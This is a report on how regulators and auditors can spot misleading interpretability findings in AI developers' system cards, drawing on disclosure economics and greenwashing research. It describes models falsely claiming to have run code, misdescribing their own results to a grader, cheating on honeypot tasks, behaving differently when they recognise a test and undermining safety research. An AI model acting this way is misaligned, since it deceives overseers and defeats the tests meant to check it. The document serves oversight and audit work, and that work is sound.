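# How regulators and auditors can detect misleading interpretability reports from AI developers

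## What interpretability reports contain and how they can mislead

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. The companies that build the largest language models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, employ interpretability researchers and publish some of their findings. An interpretability report is a developer's published account of what its model computes internally, or of why it gave an output, offered as evidence about the model. A developer may use it to support a large claim, such as that a model has no hidden aims or that its good conduct in tests will continue after release.

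People outside the company can rarely check the claims in an interpretability report. Most of the analyses require white-box access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Customers have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and receive outputs. The developer also decides which analyses to run, keep and publish. Regulators face a similar situation in environmental policy, where companies measure and describe their own pollution and some practise greenwashing, making an organisation or product look better for the environment than it is.

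### How researchers read a model's internals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. These lists, called activations, hold what the model has computed about the text so far. Engineers don't assign meanings to the individual numbers, and a person can't learn anything by looking at the raw list. Interpretability methods turn the list into something a person can use.

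The simplest interpretability method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested. She collects activations from texts that are plainly tests and from texts that are plainly not, then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for activations x from the first group and low for those from the second. If the probe then sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the two groups, such as the length of the texts.

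A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any given token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. In 2024 OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* presented an autoencoder with 16 million features, one of which the company labelled as phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. Labels can be far more dramatic. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods Anthropic applied to its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion"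 and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In such cases the researchers measured a direction in a space of numbers. The word "guilt" is their interpretation of the texts that activate it, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell how well it fits.

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs and observes how its behaviour changes. Anthropic has suppressed directions that represent "this is a test" and rerun the safety test to see whether the model behaves worse. Steering gives evidence about causes, which neither a probe nor a feature label can give alone. However, a large enough change in almost any direction disrupts a model, so the result means little without the right controls.

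The newest kind of evidence reads most like plain testimony and needs the most care. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for putting a model's internal state into English. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list resemble the original, on the reasoning that the reconstructor can succeed only if the description carries real information.

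That reward depends only on reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly encourage explanations to be interpretable or faithful to the model. An explanation could therefore include one phrase that contains the information needed for reconstruction and several others that only sound right. The researchers found that explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. Their results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about the activations, but weaker evidence that any given sentence in an explanation is true.

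Post-hoc explanations are older, and companies use them mostly for single decisions. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, a separate method varies the applicant's details one at a time and lists the inputs that mattered most. The list approximates the model, and different approximations can produce different lists, so whoever picks the method has some influence over the result. Fairwashing is the abuse of this freedom to make an unfair model look fair. A list headed by income and existing debt looks harmless even if the model relies heavily on postcode, which correlates with ethnicity.

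### What the published reports look like

Interpretability findings about commercial language models often reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards grew out of model cards, which were originally short information sheets. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight of these release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and finds the same progression in all of them. The company condenses internal test results into scores or labels, ties those to a safety policy it wrote itself, then adds selected figures and outside assessments, and finally presents release as acceptable. Samadi judges a card by whether an outsider can follow the path from a measured behaviour to the decision to release. A longer card isn't necessarily easier to follow in this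 way, and Samadi thinks length can itself make a card opaque.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, came out on 1 September. About four of its more than 200 pages analyze the model's internals. As it had for its July *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave an AI investigator, itself a Claude model, a set of transcripts with written readouts of the activations behind them. It instructed the investigator to find places where the internal state differed from what the model had said or done. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, which people reviewed.

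The published result lists ten patterns of behaviour. In one, the model leaves out a caveat that it internally treats as important. In another, it represents the user as having approved a drastic action when the user had approved nothing. In a third, the model reasons at length about whether to do something harmful, but the readouts suggest that it had decided before it began reasoning. Anthropic concludes that the patterns match those of earlier models and that none of them indicates a significant misalignment concern, where misalignment means having aims or habits that the developer did not intend.

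Two of the ten patterns come with a worked example. In the first, the model spent many simulated months in conversation with an emotionally dependent user and behaved well throughout, steering the person towards friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, yet the readouts described the conversation in phrases such as "a reward-model scoring example". In the second, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The readouts at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

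These examples differ in how much a reader must take on trust. The game transcript is enough to show that the model's statement was false, because the model had no tools that could have made it true. Only the claim that the model internally registered the falsehood depends on the readouts. In the emotional-support case, nearly everything depends on them. The model did consider, at one late point in its visible reasoning, whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test, which lends some support. But the readouts might reflect only that the text looked machine-written, and the published example does not settle which explanation is right.

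The interpretability section contains very few numbers. Anthropic rated each behaviour on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state revealed about the model's motives, but the section includes none of the ratings. It also omits how many transcripts the investigator read, how often each pattern occurred, and how often the readouts were wrong. Anthropic does disclose that monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so they don't represent ordinary use, and that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version that customers received. The lack of figures is not simply Anthropic's usual reporting style, because elsewhere in the same card it reports results from an automated behavioural audit of about 720 investigations per model, with confidence intervals, and from an honesty test of 904 prompts.

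Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. In its summary, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to its redacted *Risk Report* (2026). One step in that report's argument is that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", and interpretability findings form part of such assessments. Four pages of readouts can therefore provide a small part of the support for a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

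The card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also gives a figure for evaluation awareness in Opus 5.5. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains how Anthropic calculated the figure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs of such awareness. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

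This is clearly better than a list of examples, because a reader can compare models and an auditor with access could recompute the figure, but it is still easy to misread. A score of 6 requires that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Transcripts that show awareness without that connection score between 2 and 5 and are left out of the percentage. The share of tests that Opus 5.5 recognised as tests could therefore be well above 36%. cheema objects to the confusing wording and incomplete results, and objects more strongly that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. That effect matters more than the percentage to someone deciding how far to trust the safety tests.

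The Opus 5.5 card does include work by an outside evaluator, METR (2026), which tests advanced models. METR had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days and used five tasks to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR states that it did not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. A hurried reader could easily assume that METR had also checked the card's claims about the model's internals.

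Anthropic attracts much of this criticism because it publishes much of the material. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was a research publication about a method, separate from the evidence for any particular release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, and OpenAI measures, among other things, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how someone will grade it. This measure can reveal a good deal, but because it relies on text the model produces, it misses cases where the model recognizes that it is being graded and doesn't write that down. Six days after publication, OpenAI amended the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

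For Gemini 3 Pro, as Samadi describes, Google published a short model card, a longer report under its safety framework and a supplement on methods, and a reader needs all three to reconstruct the argument. According to the model card, Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's "Critical Capability Levels", but a reader needs the longer report to learn what those levels are. Google DeepMind has also released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download and examine. This is real openness about interpretability, though it covers small open models and not the ones Google sells.

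People can criticize a figure such as 36% only if a company has published it. Counting the complaints against each developer would therefore mostly measure how much each developer discloses.

### One finding, four faults

A report can mislead readers for different reasons, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A developer runs 400 safety tests on a new model. A probe indicates that the model recognised 120 of them (30%) as tests. The model complied with a harmful request in 8 tests (2%). The researchers then suppress the "this is a test" direction and rerun all 400 tests, and the model complies in 36 (9%). A fair report would include all three percentages, because the 9% suggests that the 2% understates how often the model would comply if it did not recognise tests.

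| Fault | What the developer prints | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The model recognised 3% of our tests." | The researchers know that the figure is 30%. |
| Selective disclosure | "The model recognised 30% of our tests and complied with harmful requests in 2%." | Both figures are true. The developer omits the 9%. |
| Cosmetic reporting | Two pages of coloured activation maps from one polite conversation, and a promise to keep looking inside models. | The reader learns no rate, and the developer changes nothing in its testing. |
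| Honest error | "The model recognised 3% of our tests." | A script read only the first 40 tests, found 12 recognitions and divided by 400. Nobody noticed. |

The report would contain the same sentence whether somebody lied or made an honest error, so an auditor cannot tell which happened by reading it closely. An auditor with the 400 transcripts and the probe can show that the 3% figure is wrong, which may be enough for a correction. To show that somebody lied, the auditor needs evidence of what people at the company knew, such as logs of the analysis, earlier drafts, or messages in which a researcher mentions the 30% figure.

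Selective disclosure sometimes leaves more evidence. If the developer describes its steering method but gives no steering result, a careful reader will notice that the result is missing. If the report never mentions steering, only a record of the analyses the company ran will reveal the 9% result. Even then, the omission may be innocent. For example, the team may have distrusted the steering run because the model's answers had become garbled. The regulator must establish intent before punishing the developer, but it can demand publication without doing so.

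Readers can judge cosmetic reporting from the page better than any other fault. Without access to the model, they can see that two pages of pictures contain no rate, no comparison and no result that could have come out badly for the developer. To judge the other half of the definition, that the report changes nothing in the company's conduct, they need to know something about what happened afterwards.

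Anthropic keeps a public change log in its card for Claude Opus 4.5, and one entry corrects a caption that gave a figure the wrong number. That looks like a trivial, honest error, and one would expect an honest developer to keep such a log. Other cases are harder to classify. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" during certain reckless acts. The statement is unflattering to the model, so Anthropic is unlikely to have included it to make the model look good. Whether it is accurate depends on how much "aware" is meant to imply, and competent researchers could disagree about that after looking at the same activations.

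These critics do not accuse a developer of falsifying or deliberately slanting an interpretability report, which would be a far more serious charge. cheema complains of incomplete disclosure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of another Anthropic card, calls that card thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, partly because the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, writes about the launch page for Opus 5.5 and its benchmark scores. He complains that nobody outside the company is in a position to check, and says outright that he is not alleging dishonesty.

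The lack of accusations from these readers offers little reassurance, because it is roughly what one would expect whether the reports were honest or not. Maier's point about benchmarks applies more strongly to activations, which customers never see. If a developer invented a readout, the page would look exactly like a genuine one, and a critic working from the page would have no grounds for an accusation.

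### Where the environmental comparison holds

Environmental regulators have had decades to compare what companies report with what they emit, and the parties are in much the same position as in AI. A company knows more about its own plant than any outsider does, gains from looking clean, and often pays the auditor who checks it. Researchers have studied whether reports became more accurate and pollution fell when governments changed the rules. AI oversight is too young to have a record like that, so environmental regulation is the best available guide to how companies respond when they are required to report on themselves.

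The comparison is weaker when it comes to measurement. An inspector can put an instrument into a factory chimney and measure how much dust each cubic metre of gas contains. A second inspector with a calibrated instrument should get nearly the same answer, and if the company reported half that amount, its figure is wrong. There is often no agreed true answer for the claim that a model "internally represents the user as having approved". A probe and a written readout may disagree, and there is no third instrument that everyone accepts for settling the disagreement. The instruments are also not independent of the model they measure. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder begin as copies of that model, and in the Anthropic cards the developer builds them.

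Anyone with access to a stored model and transcript can run the same text through the same weights and get very nearly the same activations, so an auditor can repeat a measurement. Researchers can also test an interpretability method by training a model to have a particular hidden fault and checking whether the method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a version of this test with a deliberately misaligned model, and investigators who had the written readouts did better than those using the baseline methods. Such tests can expose a method that doesn't work, though a method that passes may still miss faults that arose by accident.

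The lessons from chimneys therefore apply most directly to the parts of an interpretability report that someone could count again, such as the number of transcripts, the share above a threshold, the model version and the list of analyses run, and least to the words a developer attaches to those numbers. An auditor can recompute the 36% for Opus 5.5 if Anthropic hands over the transcripts, the readouts and the judge's instructions. But repeating the measurement will not resolve the scientific dispute over whether "awareness" is the right name for what the 36% counts.

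## Reading a report for what it leaves out

An auditor who has only the published report can still learn from what it leaves out. If she knows the developer ran an analysis, a missing result is a reason for suspicion, but it may mean nothing if the developer might not have run the analysis at all. Economists worked out this difference in the 1980s when studying sellers and company managers, and their reasoning applies to AI developers with little change.

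### What a reader can infer from silence

Suppose every developer runs the same safety analysis, which scores a model from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Each developer may publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Readers would at first guess that a silent developer scored 50, so every developer with a higher score publishes it. Readers then notice that only the lower half is silent and cut their guess to 25. Now developers between 25 and 50 do better by publishing, the guess drops to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer that scored 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this argument unravelling. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version of it. If it held in practice, a regulator could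 leave disclosure to the market.

Unravelling breaks down when readers can't tell whether a result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses managers who may or may not have received private information about their company. Because some silent managers have nothing to report, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

The scoring example shows how many can hide. Let p be the probability that a developer holds a result, and suppose that everybody knows p. A developer that holds a result hides any score below a threshold x, written as a fraction of 100. A reader who meets silence then faces a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their models average ½. A further share p·x are hiding a score below x, and their models average x/2. The average over all silent developers is therefore

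((1 − p)·½ + p·x·x/2) / ((1 − p) + p·x)

A developer whose score sits exactly at the threshold gains nothing by either choice, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution for several values of p, with the shares that follow from it, is:

| Chance that a developer holds a result | Developers hide scores below | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
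|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

If half of developers have a result, a reader should lower her estimate only from 50 to 41 when a developer doesn't report one, because seven in ten silent developers have no result to withhold. If nine in ten have a result, she should lower her estimate from 50 to 24, because about two-thirds of the silent developers are withholding one.

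A regulator can use this without demanding publication, by requiring developers to run a particular analysis on every new model. The requirement pushes p towards 1, so a developer can no longer plausibly suggest that it has no result. In the invented example of the developer with 400 safety tests, the model complied with harmful requests in 2% of tests, and in 9% once researchers had suppressed the "this is a test" direction. A reader who knows that the law requires the suppressed run will look for the second figure, which she might otherwise never think to look for. But somebody has to check that developers comply, and the analysis has to be hard to botch on purpose. A developer could suppress the direction so crudely that the model's answers turn to nonsense, then report that the run was inconclusive.

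Readers also have to draw the inference, and many don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) with a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or send a blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher ones. Receivers knew that the sender had always seen the number, so p was 1 and unravelling should have been nearly complete. Instead, senders showed the high numbers and often withheld the low ones, and many receivers who got a blank guessed too high. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so withholding low numbers was a sensible response to credulous receivers. Receivers grew more sceptical after repeated feedback.

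People who read system cards get very little feedback of that kind, because they rarely learn what a missing result was. Suppose, in the scoring example, that every developer has a result and everybody knows it, but half of readers still take silence to mean an average score of 50. A developer that cares about the average opinion of its readers will then hide any score below 33. With such readers, requiring developers to run the analysis would help less than the table suggests, and a critic who publicly points out the missing result would help more.

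Punishing selective disclosure can lead companies to disclose less. *Greenwash* (Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, 2011) models a company with more than one environmental activity, each of which may succeed or fail. The company may advertise a success and keep quiet about a failure. An activist group may then audit the company and, if it finds the hidden failure, run a damaging campaign against it. The company can avoid this punishment by disclosing everything or by disclosing nothing, because outsiders can't be sure that a silent company knew its own results. Under some conditions it chooses silence, and the public doesn't learn about its successes or its failures. In the model, a company is less inclined to disclose when the public already expects it to perform well, because advertising a success then adds little to its reputation.

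The invented developer faces the same choice. If it risks a penalty for printing 30% and 2% without the 9%, it may print all three, or it may drop interpretability from its system card altogether. Stricter liability law could prompt the same response. As a counterweight, Lyon and Maxwell argue for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which are internal procedures for tracking their own pollution. This fits Dye's argument, because a company with such a system can't easily claim ignorance, so outsiders can infer more from its silence.

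These models and the parlour game do not measure how much real companies leave out. To measure that, researchers have needed independent information about what the companies could have reported.

### How researchers have measured omissions in company reports

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, 2016) measures selective disclosure using estimates from Trucost, a research firm that puts a monetary value on the environmental damage companies cause. For each company, the measure is the share of relevant environmental indicators it reported minus the share of its estimated damage that those indicators covered. For example, a company that reports eight of ten indicators may look open, but if the missing two account for 70% of its damage, it has reported 80% of the indicators and only 30% of the damage, a gap of 50 percentage points.

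The sample covered 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. The researchers attribute this to closer scrutiny of the worst polluters. The study is observational, so other differences between countries may explain part of the pattern. If AI is similar, the developers most likely to disclose selectively may be those whose cards few people read.

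Choosing what to count can also slant a total. From the 1990s, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies could record cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report individual projects instead of its total emissions, and it had some freedom to choose the baseline for measuring a cut. An electricity company that saved two million tonnes at one plant while adding five million elsewhere could truthfully register a reduction of two million. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities told the registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell among utilities that stayed out. Participation had no significant effect on a utility's emissions per unit of electricity.

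Kim and Lyon's result is the clearest warning for readers of interpretability reports, because the utilities could mislead without printing a false number. A list of worked examples from a model's internals resembles the utilities' lists of projects. Each example may be accurate, but readers still can't tell from them whether the model as a whole has become better or worse. Kim and Lyon could compare the projects with a total because utilities burn measurable amounts of fuel. An auditor of an AI developer has no such total unless the developer counts every transcript it examined.

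Researchers have also used software to analyse the wording of more reports than a person could read. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, trained a language model called ClimateBert to recognise statements about climate risk in company reports. They applied it to more than 800 companies that had publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which recommended what companies should tell investors about climate risk. The recommendations cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The researchers concluded that support for the task force was mostly cheap talk, and that companies chose to report mainly information of little importance to investors. Disclosure was particularly poor on strategy and on metrics and targets, where a company has to make commitments that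 readers can later check.

*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), a later paper by the same four researchers, calculated what share of a company's climate commitments contained nothing specific. Companies with a higher share also had faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. This correlation connects a property of the text with conduct outside it, but it doesn't show that vague writing causes pollution. A classifier that rewards specific wording will also reward specific statements about trivial matters.

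An auditor can apply the same distinction to a system card by hand. "We will continue to study the model's internals" commits a developer to nothing. If the developer instead promises to rerun the behavioural tests on the next model with test recognition suppressed, and to print both rates, a reader can check a few months later whether it did. The subtraction that Marquis, Toffel and Zhou used is harder to apply, because nobody has measured the importance of AI safety results the way Trucost priced pollution. An auditor would have to judge how far each missing result could change the developer's conclusion, and should publish those weights so that others can dispute them.

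### The evaluation-awareness results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so evidence about one is generally relevant to the other. The 43% figure for evaluation awareness comes from the accompanying system card.

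The definition behind this figure is stricter than its name suggests. As cheema quotes it, a transcript counts only if the model internally treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". On a plain reading, Anthropic is reporting that its AI judge found signs of an effect on the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. The figure would include effects in either direction, without separating them. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have granted, which makes it look safer in the audit than it is. It might also take a reckless step because it believes nobody can get hurt, which makes it look less safe than it is.

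cheema finds no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes behaviour. That estimate is also needed to judge Mythos 5.2 against a standard that Anthropic set for itself. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model with an awareness rate of 100% would still be perfectly invariant, and its safety tests would be trustworthy, if it behaved the same way when it didn't think it was being tested. The awareness rate alone therefore can't show how close Mythos 5.2 comes to invariance.

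Anthropic could more easily address the complaint about incomplete results by printing how many transcripts received each score from 1 to 10. Readers could then see how many fell just short of the 6 needed to count. The scale itself would still be a problem, because scores from 2 to 5 combine two groups that a careful reader would want separated: transcripts where the model recognised the test but this did not affect its choices, and transcripts where the evidence of awareness is merely weak.

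If Anthropic scored about 720 transcripts, the number of investigations per model in its September audit, the margin of error on 43% would be about 3.6 percentage points either way. Chance would then not easily explain the rise from 36% in Opus 5.5, but the one-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, at 35%, could easily be due to chance. This assumes that the transcripts are independent, and an audit that reuses scenarios will have a wider margin.

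As in Dye's model, whether readers should treat the missing estimate as bad news depends on whether Anthropic has one. Anthropic certainly has a method for producing it, since its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, the kind of experiment that yields such an estimate. The results of earlier experiments can't simply replace a new one, because steering against test recognition increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on it in another Claude model. But the 5.2 models came only ten weeks after their predecessors, and a team short of time may not have run the experiment or may not have trusted its results. The missing estimate justifies asking Anthropic about it and thinking somewhat less of the audit, but it doesn't justify an accusation.

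An auditor should first ask whether Anthropic ran the experiment on this model. The answer is useful even if the company won't share the result, because it sets p, the probability that the company ran the experiment, to 1 or 0. It is also a factual claim that the company can later be held accountable for.

cheema's post had a score of 2 and no comments on 12 November, the day it appeared, so there was no reply from Anthropic to weigh. Little follows from that. A company can't reasonably answer every blog post within a day, and a reader has no grounds for thinking that the right people at Anthropic had seen this one.

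An outsider had meanwhile tried to measure the effect without access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built so that the model can cheat and appear to succeed. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous model's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

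The effect is large and in the direction that should worry a safety auditor. But it comes from a single environment, and peralice chose the added line because it had been the most revealing change in earlier work. peralice calls the results very tentative and, after a reader's comment, withdrew the post's first title, which had called the model very paranoid. The experiment measures the effect of telling the model about a test, whereas Anthropic's 43% concerns tests that the model recognises by itself. The model may already have been suspicious in some of the runs without the added line, so the rate for a wholly unsuspecting model could be higher than 34%.

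peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across the whole honeypot benchmark, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, and at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. When a grading program marked some runs as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected a fault in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A developer could truthfully publish only the favourable 10% figure, but readers would probably misunderstand it.

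The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, obtained a much higher figure for awareness. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure and Anthropic's can both be correct, because the two organisations counted different things and used different tests. AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which a judge connected the awareness to a choice. A set of scenarios that looks more artificial will also produce more suspicion in the same model. The difference between the figures therefore does not show that Anthropic understated the true rate by half.

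AISI's 96% figure measures how often it occurs to the model that it may be in a test, which Anthropic's figure does not, but it covers only AISI's own tests. Anthropic's August Risk Report had listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. AISI's figure makes that warning look well founded, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves differently as a result.

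### Regressions beneath a reassuring headline

A developer can report a bad result and still mislead most readers by putting it where few will look. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines Anthropic's card for this problem. It comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged how open and checkable each was. They did not test the models.

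Simula's researchers found three ways in which Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors. In tests by AISI, which Anthropic reported in the card, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula judged that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

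Simula's objection is about emphasis, so it is harder to prove than an omission and easier for a developer to dispute. Any summary must omit things, and reasonable people will disagree about what to include. But the test that Marquis, Toffel and Zhou applied to pollution roughly works here. A summary that mentions most of the safety results still covers only a small share of what matters if it leaves out the ones that deteriorated most.

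The researchers also identify changes that seem specific to Anthropic. The company stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, meaning test questions and answers that had ended up in the model's training data. It also added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula finds that Anthropic still discloses more about contamination than OpenAI or Google. A company can become less open than it was last year and remain more open than its competitors, so an auditor who compares its card only with theirs will miss the decline.

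Several of the other faults occur across the industry. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because these depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to customers, and similar practices are common among the other leading developers. If every developer omits the same measurement, its absence from a particular card is poor evidence that this developer has something to hide, and a ranking of developers would not reveal the problem. It is better evidence that no developer expects to be penalized for the omission. A regulator can change that for all of them at once by specifying in advance what they must report.

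### A procedure for reading a report

An auditor can check for most of these faults in a day or two, using the new report, the developer's previous ones and a spreadsheet. She should start with the denominators, finding out what the developer counted for each percentage and how many cases there were. Anthropic states in the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). In ten million completions, that would allow for nearly a thousand cases. She should also ask for both rates behind any ratio, because "seven times as likely" could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

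Readers also need a threshold to interpret some numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this point about Anthropic's tests of whether the newer model could replace rare experts in weapons development. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, while no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what kind of higher number would have changed that conclusion. Unless a developer states this in advance, readers can't tell whether any result would have.

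Next she should compare the tables of contents to find measures that have disappeared since the last report. In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave evaluation awareness about fourteen pages, with separate headings for measuring it, for inhibiting it and for the model's unspoken awareness of graders during training. The September card has none of those headings. It has one for awareness of graders that the model puts into words, and a general one for white-box analyses, which covers about four pages. The missing measurements may now sit under a broader heading, so the auditor should search the card for them and ask the developer about any she can't find. She should also check new measures, since a developer may have introduced one because it flatters the latest model. Anthropic guarded against this in the Mythos 5.2 card by printing the awareness rates of three earlier models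 beside the new model's.

A developer may change a measure's definition but keep its name, so the auditor should copy each definition word for word into her spreadsheet, beside the number it produced. The April card's heading refers to evaluation awareness that the model does not verbalize, while the November measure counts awareness that shapes a choice. A graph combining numbers from the two cards would plot two different things. Changing the cut-off also makes figures incomparable. On a scale from 1 to 10, a developer can lower the reported rate by counting scores of 7 and above instead of 6 and above, with no change in the model. If the definition has changed, the developer should recalculate one of the figures so that both use the same definition. An auditor with access to the scores can do this herself.

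Comparing the summary with the body takes longest, and it is where Simula found the most serious fault. An auditor can list every result in the body that got worse since the last model, then mark which of them appear in the summary. It also helps to note which model each result is compared with, because a developer can make almost any result look like progress by choosing a weak predecessor. The summary of the September card does fairly well here. Anthropic reports in it that Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5, and that it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic also reports that it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.

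The same summary contains nothing from the white-box analyses, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that Anthropic had examined the model's internals. Anthropic may have left them out because it saw no significant concern in what it found. But it did mention interpretability findings in the summary of its June card for Mythos 5, so someone who reads only the summaries would see the subject dropped within three months.

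Correction logs are easy to skim too quickly. Anthropic placed a log at the front of that June card two days after publication. Most entries are minor, such as a switch to American spelling and corrections to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. One changes the setting at which Fable 5 performed best on a benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". Another, on a matter of policy, refers to the earlier version's description of Anthropic's safeguards around the development of frontier language models. The log also records a "minor error" in the description of one figure's results, but omits what the error was and whether correcting it made the model look better or worse. An auditor should therefore save the first version of a report on the day it appears and compare it with the corrected version.

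## Telling a representative explanation from a chosen one

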